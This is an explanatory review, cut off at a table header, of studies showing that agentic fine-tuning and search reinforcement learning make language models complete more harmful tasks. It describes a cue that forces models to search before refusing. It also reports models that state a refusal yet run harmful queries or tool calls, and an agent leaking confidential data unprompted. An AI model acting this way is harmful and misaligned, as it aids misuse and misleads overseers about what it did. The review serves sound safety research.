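# Compliance with harmful tasks after training language models to use tools and act as agents

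## How chat models learn to refuse and what agentic training adds

A chat model is a language model that replies to typed requests. Developers train most chat models to decline requests for help with serious harm, such as writing malware or planning a fraud. Increasingly, they also train these models to act as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by searching the web, running code or operating other software. This is called agentic fine-tuning, and its data usually contains no harmful requests or answers. Yet Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that models carried out more harmful tasks after such training than before, and other studies from 2024 to 2026 often found the same. The reason is in dispute. The training may weaken the models' tendency to refuse, or the tendency may survive but take effect less often when a harmful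 request is presented as a task that requires tools.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across billions of tokens of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers teach it to do so by training it on many requests, each paired with a good answer. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Model providers typically do this before release, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). Some safety training uses written examples of harmful requests followed by polite refusals, but much of it uses preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model is rewarded for the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Direct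 preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward and raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair. The stages overlap, since some instruction datasets already contain refusals.

Training a model to follow instructions does not by itself teach it to refuse harmful ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, only on general instructions. They then read 50 of its replies to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe.

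Safety training has also consisted mostly of text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the time of Claude 4, in 2025, nearly all of Anthropic's training of its Claude models against harmful behaviour consisted of chats with a user and no tool calls. A shorter account, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, adds that most of these exercises put a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt in the user's message, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). Kutasov and colleagues think this was enough for models that people used mainly in chat, but not for agents. However, their evidence concerns blackmail and sabotage by the model in fictional dilemmas, rather than obedience to harmful requests.

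### Tool calls and trajectories

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find out when the town library opens on Saturday and to put a visit in the calendar. The model's prompt includes a list of available tools. The model first writes a tool call, which is a short structured output containing the name of a tool, `web_search`, and a query. The program around the model runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model sees. The search shows that the library opens at ten o'clock, so the model calls `create_event` with a title, a date and an hour. The calendar software returns a confirmation, and the model writes a final answer to the user. The full record of the task, including any reasoning the model wrote, both calls, both results and the final answer, is called a trajectory.

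A model that uses tools still produces only text, but unlike in chat, some of that text makes other software act, so a refusal in the final answer comes too late if a harmful call has already run. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) measures cases in which a model refuses in writing but calls the tool anyway. The paper also reports training models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the data, to test whether this would reduce harmful tool use. Harmful use of the tool fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Other runs were inconclusive, and each successful result rests on a single training run. Training on text refusals therefore sometimes carries over to tool calls, but it can't be relied on to do so.

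### Two kinds of agentic fine-tuning

One way to make an agent is to have the model imitate recorded trajectories in which a person or a stronger model completed the task. The objective is the ordinary one for fine-tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it for chat as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

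where θ stands for the weights of the chat model, Δθ for the change that training makes to them, *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's input and *a* for the recorded answer. In words: change the weights so that the recorded answers become as probable as possible. For an agent, the "answer" is the next step of the trajectory and the input is everything that came before it.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs no recorded solutions. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, set out the cycle for a widely used method called GRPO. A training environment picks a task. The model makes several attempts at it. A reward function gives each attempt a score *r*, and the training program then computes an advantage for each attempt:

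$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. For example, a model might try four times to book a table, with a reward of 1 for a finished booking and 0 otherwise. If one attempt succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the success gets an advantage of +1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that task.

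Imitation rewards matching recorded trajectories, and reinforcement learning rewards finishing the task, so neither objective includes refusal. Trajectories of harmless tasks contain no refusals to imitate. Under reinforcement learning, a model that declines a harmless task fails it, and when another attempt succeeds, the update makes declining less likely. This may be desirable for harmless tasks, but its effect on harmful requests is uncertain because benign training includes none. The full version of GRPO also penalises drift from a reference model, usually the one that training started from, which protects old behaviour in general but does not single out refusal. Developers can deliberately add refusals to the training data. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes one such method, AgentAlign, as combining refusals of harmful agent requests with benign trajectories.

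### What research on chat had already found

Researchers were concerned that benign training data could weaken a model's safety before most agents existed. Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which already had safety training, for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They tested both models before and after this training with 330 harmful instructions based on uses that the two companies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. Training on Dolly, a similar collection, produced somewhat smaller increases.

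Qi and colleagues also trained both models on harmful examples, and a tiny dataset pushed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 90%. Huang and colleagues show that reinforcement learning with harmful rewards can undo safety training too. These cases differ from training on benign data because somebody usually wants the refusals gone, and a provider can inspect the data or the rewards for signs of that intent, which benign data doesn't contain.

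An obvious remedy is to mix safety examples into the training data. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 of them to 20,000 general instructions and found that 500 to 1,000 made the models substantially less harmful, with no visible loss of ability. With 2,000, the model became overcautious on more than half of a set of safe questions that merely sounded dangerous, such as "how do I kill weeds". But they began with LLaMA and Falcon models that did not already refuse harmful requests, so they showed that safety examples can teach refusal but did not test whether a few hundred can preserve it. Qi and colleagues tested that on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered the share of harmful responses from 31.8% only to about 20%, still far above the original 5.5%.

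In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same examples written as instructions. Even within plain text, then, a refusal learned in one form carried over imperfectly to another.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) later confirmed the basic effect in two newer small models trained on Alpaca and Dolly. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case, although changing only the random seed could move one result from 73% to 82%. Training a model on its own answers to the same questions weakened safety far less, so the damage seems to come from unfamiliar content or style in the answers rather than from updating the weights in itself.

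Fine-tuning on benign data does not always make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, trained Llama-2 on seven datasets with definite right answers, including school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. None of the seven raised harmful compliance when used in its usual format. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that safety improved in some cases and worsened in others across four models. After training on school mathematics, Qwen-3-4B gave unsafe replies to 8.5% of harmful prompts, down from 27%. Llama-3.1-8B, with the same training, was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

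Two papers from autumn 2026 report very different effects of training on Alpaca. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that three newer models trained on a cleaned version still scored close to 1, the harmless end of a five-point scale, on a standard set of harmful requests. Scores rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 when the training taught the models to answer harmless requests they had tended to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), by contrast, reports that training on 100 benign Alpaca examples raised a Llama 3.1 model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 67%. In that study the researchers had done the safety training themselves, whereas Wang and colleagues started from the finished chat models that Meta and Alibaba released. Less extensive safety training may be easier to undo, but this is a guess, because the benchmarks and judges also differ.

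The chat results give conflicting evidence about whether agentic training weakens refusal, and only tests on agents can settle the question. Trajectories full of tool calls look little like a model's own chat replies, so training on them may do damage if unfamiliar answers are the cause. But many agent tasks have a checkable goal, like the datasets that did not harm Llama-2. If a chat model initially declines some harmless agent tasks, for example because a command looks risky, then training on those tasks would resemble the case in which Wang and colleagues found damage.

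### Counting what happens to a harmful task

A model given a harmful task can refuse it, attempt it and fail, or complete it. Failed attempts are easy to overlook in chat, where agreeing to write something and writing it are nearly the same act, but agents fail often. In tests by Hahm and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without any agentic training completed 24% of harmful web tasks, refused 32%, and attempted the other 44% without completing them.

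| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Harmful requests that the model declines | Treats a failed attempt like a completed one |
| Attack success rate | Harmful tasks that the model completes, even where nobody used a special attack | Makes an incompetent model look safe |
| Harmful rate | Responses to harmful requests that a judge labels unsafe | Depends on the judge |
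| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the model declines | Gives no information about harmful requests |

A study's conclusion can depend on its choice of measure. For example, an agent given 100 harmful tasks might refuse 30 and complete 20 before training, then refuse 30 and complete 50 afterward. Its attack success rate would rise from 20% to 50%, but its willingness to attempt the tasks would be unchanged.

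Judges also make errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions often answered harmful prompts with a single letter, and that Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Papers also name their measures differently. Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of replies that contain no refusal phrase, which is closer to a non-refusal rate than to a count of completed tasks.

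### The training effect and the tool-access effect

A tuned agent differs from the chat model it came from in two respects: it has had more training, and it has tools. Write *H*(model, setting) for the share of harmful requests that a model goes along with in a given setting. The training effect compares two models in one setting:

*H*(tuned, setting) − *H*(original, setting)

Qi and colleagues isolated it by using the same system prompt before and after training. The tool-access effect compares one model in two settings:

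*H*(model, with tools) − *H*(model, chat only)

A study that compares the tuned agent using tools with the original model in plain chat measures the combined effect of the training and the tools. In a hypothetical example, the original model complies with 5% of harmful requests in chat and 25% with tools, while the tuned model complies with 45% with tools. The study would find a 40-point increase, of which only 20 points come from training.

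The tool-access effect can be large. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which tested five models with 2,304 prompts, reports that a model's refusal rate in chat did not reliably predict the safety of its tool calls. In the worst cases, the gap between the two was 66% of the requests that the model had refused in chat. To get a baseline for an agent, researchers therefore need to test the original model on the same tasks with the same tools. The training effect may also differ between settings, so a study that tests a tuned agent only in chat can miss a loss of safety that appears when the agent has tools.

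## Training on demonstrations: willingness and ability to do harm

Hahm and colleagues gave chat models harmful tasks to carry out with tools, before and after training them on demonstrations of harmless tasks. Every model completed more harmful tasks after the training. The increase came from both fewer refusals and fewer failed attempts, though in some models it came entirely from fewer failed attempts.

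### The training data and the tests

The study covers web agents, which operate websites, and code agents, which write and run programs. The web agents' demonstrations came from WebRL, an earlier project on training models to browse. The code agents' demonstrations came from CodeActInstruct, a collection of tasks that a model solves in Python. Both sets consist of ordinary tasks with no harmful requests.

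The researchers trained three small open models on each collection separately: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Zhipu's GLM-4-9B-Chat and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers also trained two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini-2.0-flash, but only on the code data.

The training made most of the agents better at ordinary tasks. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 harmless tasks on realistic websites, Llama's success rate rose from 2% to 22%, GLM's from 5% to 17% and Qwen's from 3% to 7%. Four of the five code agents improved on 124 household tasks in a text-based simulation, while the fifth, Llama, stayed at 72%.

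Hahm and colleagues built a benchmark called WebDojo to measure harm on the web. It has seven imitation websites, including a shop, a forum, a file-sharing site and an email service. Each site has ten harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse. The benchmark also has 70 harmless tasks with similar wording, such as "buy bananas at the mart" to match "buy cocaine at the mart". When the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the tasks as safe or unsafe, it labelled all 140 correctly. They used seven of the harmful tasks to develop a remedy, PING, and kept the other 63 for testing.

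The WebDojo tasks are short. The harmful ones need at most four steps, and two-thirds of them need only one or two. A program checks the address and contents of the web page to decide whether the agent completed a task, for instance whether the abusive post now appears on the page. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't".

For code, Hahm and colleagues tested their agents on 2,085 tasks from RedCode-Exec, part of the benchmark that Guo, Liu and colleagues introduced in *RedCode* (2024). Each task requires an agent to run risky code, or to write and run it from a description, inside an isolated container. A script then checks the result. If the task was to delete `/etc/passwd`, a Linux system file with information about user accounts, the script checks whether the file is still there.

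Some RedCode-Exec tasks involve code that is insecure rather than malicious, such as a badly seeded random number generator. Guo and colleagues found that agents refuse these tasks less often than dangerous operations on files or the operating system. A fairly cautious model may therefore have a low refusal rate on this test.

### Results before and after training

The tasks that an agent neither completes nor refuses are mainly failed attempts. If no task counts as both refused and completed, then

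completed + refused + neither = 100%

and any rise in completions must equal the fall in refusals plus the fall in failed attempts. Hahm and colleagues report the first two shares, and subtraction gives the third. The last column below divides completions by all the tasks that the model did not refuse.

| Model and test | Completed | Refused | Neither | Completed, as a share of tasks not refused |
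|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 44.4% → 30.2% | 35% → 67% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 69.8% → 41.3% | 28% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 82.5% → 30.2% | 15% → 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% | 41.4% → 31.3% | 51% → 68% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% | 23.0% → 26.1% | 73% → 73% |
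| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% | 35.7% → 10.9% | 62% → 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.0% → 37.0% | 29.9% → 21.0% | 50% → 67% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% | 29.9% → 19.0% | 63% → 80% |

Completions rose in all eight comparisons. On the web, Llama completed 15 of the 63 tasks before training and 39 afterward, an increase of 38.1 percentage points. Its refusals fell from 20 to 5 (23.8 points), and its failed attempts fell from 28 to 19 (14.3 points).

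Qwen's completions on the web rose even more, by 42.9 points, but its refusals also rose, from two tasks to eight. The whole increase therefore came from a drop in failed attempts, from 52 tasks to 19. GLM's web results have the same pattern, with 17 more completions, one more refusal and 18 fewer failures.

On code, GLM did the opposite. Its refusals fell by 12.2 points and its failures rose by 3.1, so the 9.1-point rise in completions came entirely from fewer refusals. The drop in refusals accounted for 16.7 points of Gemini's 27.6-point rise and 12.6 of Llama's 22.7, but only about 3 of Qwen's 27.7 and 3 of GPT-4o-mini's 11.9.

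This arithmetic assumes that no task is both refused and completed. That holds for code, because the RedCode scripts score each task as exactly one of rejection, failure or success. It may not hold for WebDojo, which checks the page and the reply separately, so an agent could in principle buy the illegal item and then write "I can't". The conclusion about Qwen would still stand, because even if all eight of its refusals after training were also completions, its failures would have fallen by at least 25 tasks.

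### More willing or more able

These results require a distinction between willingness and ability. A model has become more willing to do harm if it attempts a larger share of harmful tasks, and more able if it completes a larger share of the tasks it attempts. The refusal rate measures willingness. Completions as a share of tasks not refused measure ability. The attack success rate mixes the two:

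attack success rate = (1 − refusal rate) × completed share of tasks not refused

Some benchmarks report willingness and ability separately. *AgentHarm* (2024), which scores agents on harmful tasks, gives one score for all tasks and another for those the agent did not refuse. Under an attack that forces the model to call a tool, GPT-4o refused 40% of the tasks and scored 85% on the rest. The smaller GPT-4o mini was less able, scoring 77% on the tasks it did not refuse, but it refused only 16%, so its overall harm score was higher, at 68% against 58%.

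After training, the share of harmful web tasks that Llama completed rose from 24% to 62%. Willingness and skill both contributed, but skill probably contributed more, even though refusals fell by more than failures did. If Llama had refused as rarely as it did after training but had still completed only 35% of its attempts, it would have completed about 32% of the harmful tasks. If it had kept its old refusal rate and gained only the new skill, it would have completed about 46%.

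This calculation assumes that the tasks Llama refused before training were about as difficult as the ones it attempted. If they were much easier, losing the refusals would have mattered more. Checking how the trained model handled each of the 20 tasks Llama had refused would show how much it mattered.

GLM on code is the clearest case of a change in willingness alone. Both before and after training, it completed 73% of the tasks it did not refuse, but its refusals fell by nearly nine-tenths. On code, refusals by Gemini and Llama each fell by more than four-fifths, and on the web, Llama's fell by three-quarters. In these four comparisons, agentic fine-tuning clearly made the model more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

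The other four cases are weaker evidence. Qwen's refusal rate on code halved, but from only 6%. GPT-4o-mini started with the highest refusal rate of any model, and it fell only from 40% to 37%. GLM and Qwen each refused only two web tasks before training, so their refusals had little room to fall. Hahm and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and capability in every model and both domains. That is right if safety means the number of harmful tasks completed, but not if it means refusals.

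The prompts may partly explain why refusal rates were low before training. The web prompt instructs the agent to "try your best not to reject user's demand", and the code prompt asks it to execute code for the user whenever possible. These instructions may have suppressed refusals that the original models would have made under a neutral prompt. The same instructions were used after training, so they do not by themselves create a difference, but a tuned model may follow them more closely because it has learned to act on prompts of this kind.

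Part of the gain in ability may come from learning the command format. The web agent has to reply with one command at a time in a particular notation, and WebDojo uses the same set of commands as the WebRL training data. A chat model that can plan an online purchase can still fail because it writes a command incorrectly. Training on demonstrations would quickly correct this for both harmful and harmless purchases.

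Scores on harmless benchmarks don't track this kind of ability well. GLM's success on the household tasks rose by 50 points, yet it became no better at completing the risky code tasks it attempted. Llama's household score didn't change, while its completion rate on the code tasks it attempted rose from 51% to 68%. The harmless counterparts of WebDojo's harmful tasks are a much better control. In a separate run on the web, the tuned Llama agent completed 73% of the harmless tasks and 63% of the harmful ones. Comparing these rates with the original chat model's would show whether training had raised completion of harmful tasks more than completion of matched harmless ones.

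Some of the apparent inability could also be reluctance. WebDojo detects refusals by their wording, so an agent that stalls or declines in unusual words is counted as failing rather than refusing. If the original models often did this, the table understates how much willingness changed.

Counting only completed harmful tasks can also understate how much refusal has fallen. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B a memory of strategies from its earlier harmless tasks, without changing the model's weights. On requests to write malware, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, while its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the memory, the agent failed at more than half of the requests it did not refuse.

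Both the gain in competence and the fall in refusals matter if criminals use an agent, since a willing agent that cannot finish a task does little damage. But they call for different responses. Almost any training that makes an agent more competent will raise the attack success rate of a model that rarely refuses, and developers can't avoid this without giving up the competence. The fall in refusals is a separate problem, and GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that it need not be large.

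### How reliable the numbers are

WebDojo has only 63 tasks, so each accounts for 1.6 percentage points. Treating them as a random sample gives a rough 95% interval of 22 to 54 points for Llama's 38-point rise in completions. The rise is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Qwen's six additional refusals could be due to chance.

RedCode-Exec has far more tasks, but many are close variants of one another. Guo and colleagues wrote one example for each of 25 scenarios and had language models produce the rest, for instance by renaming variables or restructuring the code. The 2,085 tasks therefore provide less information than the same number of independent tasks would, and a change as small as GPT-4o-mini's 3-point fall in refusals is weak evidence of a real effect. Randomness in training adds further error. Each model has only one result per test, and Fraser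 and colleagues found that, in a chat setting, a different random seed could move a result by nine points.

The paper also contains conflicting figures. In the main comparison, the tuned Llama web agent completed 61.9% of harmful tasks and refused 7.9%. In the experiment that tests a fixed opening phrase as a safeguard, what appears to be the same agent without the phrase completed 76.2% and refused none. In a third experiment, the figures are 63.3% and 6.1%, which correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the set had 49 tasks. The code agent's success rate on household tasks is 72% in one place and 84% in another.

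The appendix does not explain the discrepancy. Random sampling is an unlikely cause, because Hahm and colleagues ran every benchmark at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. They may have used different training runs or revised the test between experiments, but this is a guess. The discrepancy affects the totals more than the split between refusals and failures. With 76.2% and 0%, the fall in refusals would equal 61% of the rise in completions, compared with 62% in the main comparison.

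There is a larger discrepancy between the web results in the preprint, which Hahm and colleagues posted in August 2025, and those in the version published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference. The code results are the same in both versions.

| Model, web | Completed, preprint | Completed, proceedings | Refused, preprint | Refused, proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% → 61.9% | 32.9% → 64.4% | 31.7% → 7.9% | 26.0% → 6.8% |
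| GLM-4-9B | 27.0% → 54.0% | 20.5% → 54.8% | 3.2% → 4.8% | 4.1% → 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% → 57.1% | 49.3% → 60.3% | 3.2% → 12.7% | 2.7% → 11.0% |

The percentages in the proceedings fit a test of 73 tasks rather than 63. The revision also seems incomplete, since the introduction still gives Llama's rise as 38 points while the results section gives 32.

The differences are modest for Llama and GLM but large for Qwen. Qwen's rise in completions is now 11 percentage points instead of 43, because the original chat model completes 49% of the harmful tasks instead of 14%. The ten additional tasks can't explain this, since the number that the original model completed rose from 9 to 36. Something else about the test or the scoring must have changed.

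Qwen's large gain in ability on the web is therefore doubtful. The directions of the changes are more certain. In both versions, Qwen refuses more and fails less after training, GLM's refusals barely change, and Llama's fall by about three-quarters. Llama's drop in refusals is again about three-fifths as large as its rise in completions.

### Other datasets and larger models

Guo and colleagues had earlier found a hint of the same effect in code agents. They compared four models within CodeAct, the agent framework that CodeActInstruct belongs to. The two that had received agent training, versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, had the lowest rejection rates. But the other two were versions of CodeLlama, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Models trained for a different framework, OpenCodeInterpreter, rejected more of the risky tasks, which Guo and colleagues attribute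 to protections in the framework's code.

The evidence from larger models is less direct. Shao and colleagues tested AgentGen, a version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct trained on planning tasks in automatically generated environments. On a benchmark of agent safety, it gave a smaller share of safe responses than the original model. This extends the finding to a different kind of training data and to a model nearly nine times the size of the Llama that Hahm and colleagues used. But the share of safe responses does not distinguish refusals from failed attempts, so the result does not show whether the larger model became more willing to do harm.

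The same study has better evidence on willingness from a smaller model, SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks and concentrating on the steps where it went wrong. Shao and colleagues tested it on a benchmark that measures whether an agent intends to do something unsafe separately from whether it succeeds. After training, unsafe intentions were more common in most categories of risk. In examples they describe, the trained agent carried out harmful instructions that the original agent had refused and clicked on phishing sites that it had avoided. SEAgent learned from its own attempts as well as from recorded demonstrations, so the effect does not seem to depend on imitation.

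In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 harmless trajectories and then measured how often it leaked confidential information in a test scenario where it had the opportunity but nobody asked it to. The original model leaked in 4.6% of runs. The rate rose to 15.5% after training on trajectories written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to 11.0% after training on trajectories for the same tasks written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use examples, raised it only to 7.3%.

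This is at most a partial replication, because the scenario contains no harmful request for the model to refuse. All 1,000 runs used the same prompt, and a different one might give different rates. The experiment also does not fully separate willingness from ability, since training on tool use may simply make a model better at carrying out a leak. But the Gemini and Claude trajectories came from identical tasks and instructions, so which model writes the demonstrations seems to matter as well as what they are about.

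Dixit also found that training on data that looks benign can have harmful effects. One set of trajectories contained harmful actions, such as using resources without permission, and a model trained on it leaked in 24.9% of runs. Removing every harmful action before training lowered the rate only to 24.6%. A developer who screened demonstrations for harmful actions would accept the filtered dataset, even though training on it made leaks five times as common.

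## Reinforcement learning for search

Reinforcement learning can make an agent less safe, even though it uses no demonstrations from which the model could pick up bad habits. Two research groups tested this on chat models trained to answer factual questions with a search engine. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) found that the trained models refused harmful requests about as firmly as before but were more likely to send harmful queries. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that training made agents' answers more harmful with one learning algorithm and less harmful with another.

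### How a model learns to search

Both groups followed a method that Jin, Zeng and colleagues introduced in *Search-R1* (2025). Suppose the model is trained on a question about who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The model first reasons in writing that it needs to find the country, then writes a query about Ramírez Pech between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the program around the model runs the search and adds the top results to the text. The results show that the party is Mexican, so the model reasons again and searches for the winner of Mexico's election. The attempt ends when the model writes "Andrés Manuel López Obrador" between another pair of markers, or when it runs out of permitted actions.

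A program then compares the answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues use only this reward. Yang and colleagues add a reward for using the right format, and Zhan and colleagues add a small penalty for using the wrong one. In all three versions, a query earns credit only by leading to a correct answer.

Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

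$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x;R)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x;R)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x;R)\big]$$

*x* is a question from the training set *D*, *y* is the whole attempt, *R* is the search engine and *r* is the reward. π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the frozen reference model. The KL divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how differently the two models would respond, and β sets the weight of the penalty on that difference. *D* contains only harmless questions, so the penalty compares the two models only on those and, at best, indirectly limits changes in how the model responds to harmful requests.

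The search results are part of the attempt, but the model didn't write them. Jin and colleagues therefore leave them out of the update, which adjusts only the probabilities of the model's own words.

Both later studies used GRPO and PPO, a learning algorithm that scores each attempt against a second network's prediction of the reward rather than against the average of several attempts. Jin and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning improved by 41% over systems that simply retrieve documents and answer from them.

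### Firm refusals, harmful queries

Yang and colleagues (revised 2026) trained chat versions of four models: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. They trained each model with two algorithms and, for each algorithm, with either a 2018 copy of Wikipedia or the web through Google to search, which made 16 configurations. They used only one random seed per configuration, so the study can't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

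The tests used 1,170 single-sentence harmful instructions from four public collections, on subjects such as cybercrime and fake news. On a scale of 1 to 5, a judge model rated how firmly the agent refused, how harmless its response was and how harmless each of its queries was. The researchers rescaled these ratings to 0–100, so a refusal score of 92.5 is an average rating, not the percentage of requests refused. On 100 requests that people also rated, the judge's ratings were within one point of theirs in 82% to 92% of cases, depending on the measure.

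With Wikipedia search, training barely changed the refusal scores, which went from 91.8 to 92.5 for Qwen-7B and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. With web search, the scores fell slightly, from 95.8 to 91.1 for Qwen and from 98.8 to 97.2 for Llama. The trained Qwen often still declined and then offered something safer, a behavior from its earlier training. When asked how to launder money, it searched for the legal consequences of money laundering.

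The search queries from the trained Llama and Qwen-14B models were less safe than their final answers, so an evaluation of the answers alone would have rated both models safe. Before training, Llama typically refused harmful requests outright and rarely searched. After training, it issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search, even though its refusal and answer-safety scores stayed above 96. The trained Qwen-14B had a refusal score of 94.5 but a query-safety score of only 22.8.

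A harmful web search followed by a refusal may do little damage, since it only fetches text. But the results enter the model's context, where they can influence the rest of the response.

### Searching before refusing

Yang and colleagues then used a short cue to make the models search before they could refuse. Some versions were instructions that any user could type, while others required control over the start of the model's reply. All of them made the trained models much less safe, reducing refusal by up to 23.8%, answer safety by up to 31.8% and query safety by up to 69.6%.

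The paper presents these percentage falls in query safety as comparisons with the models before search training, but the numbers match a comparison of each trained model with and without the cue, so they measure the cue's effect. For example, Llama's query safety with web search fell from 37.5 without the cue to 11.4 with it, a drop of 69.6%. An abstract of *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives larger falls of 41.2%, 66.6% and 82.4%. It uses an older scale, which divides each fall by the gap between the trained chat model and a model that had the search training but no chat training.

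Measuring the effect of training requires giving the original chat models the same cue. The paper reports their scores elsewhere, in its experiments on a remedy and on the models' activations. The table compares them with the scores of the models trained with PPO, averaged over four versions of the cue and both kinds of search.

| Model and measure | After training, no cue (Wikipedia / web) | After training, with cue | Before training, with cue |
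|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, refusal | 92.5 / 91.1 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen-7B, answer safety | 89.5 / 91.0 | 72 | 75 |
| Qwen-7B, query safety | 72.3 / 64.7 | 30 | 36–37 |
| Llama-3B, refusal | 97.1 / 97.2 | 81 | 79 |
| Llama-3B, answer safety | 96.2 / 96.2 | 79 | 78 |
| Llama-3B, query safety | 41.3 / 37.5 | 18 | 23–28 |

In these averages, only query safety clearly falls further in the trained models than in the original ones, by roughly 5 to 10 points, although Yang and colleagues report that all three measures do. The original models already refused much less firmly when they had to search first, and training with PPO added little or nothing to that drop. The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate experiments that may have used different requests and versions of the cue. GRPO lowered query safety more than PPO did, so training with GRPO probably has a larger effect.

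Training also changed how the model searched after its first query. The trained model's queries were less safe than the original Qwen's from the first query through the fifth, and it tended to keep searching until it had an answer. In an example about money laundering, the original model responded to the cue with one safe search and stopped, while the trained model made three harmful searches, each about a different step of the crime.

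Two more tests help explain the cue's effect. In the first, the researchers made the trained models open with a phrase of agreement and no search. Qwen's query safety stayed at 60 or above, compared with 39 or below when it had to search first, so preventing an immediate refusal was not enough to produce the full effect in Qwen. The difference was much smaller in Llama. In the second test, the reply opened with a refusal and went straight on to a search. With Wikipedia search, Qwen's refusal score remained at 92.5, but its query safety fell to 46 and its answer safety fell from 89.5 to 70.9. A model can evidently state a refusal and still search for harmful material and use what it finds.

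### Separating the tools from the training

Zhan and colleagues used no such cue. They compared a plain chat model, the same model with a search tool, and the agent after it was trained only for correct answers. This comparison separates the effect of tool access from the effect of training.

They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on about 79,000 questions and answers and let each agent search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times per request. The safety tests used 919 prompts from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), 313 from StrongREJECT and 500 from WildTeaming, which disguises harmful requests through tactics such as role-play. A judge model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The table shows the harmful rates for agents trained with PPO, and its last two columns show differences in percentage points.

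| Model and test | Plain model | Untrained agent | Trained agent | Tool-access effect | Training effect |
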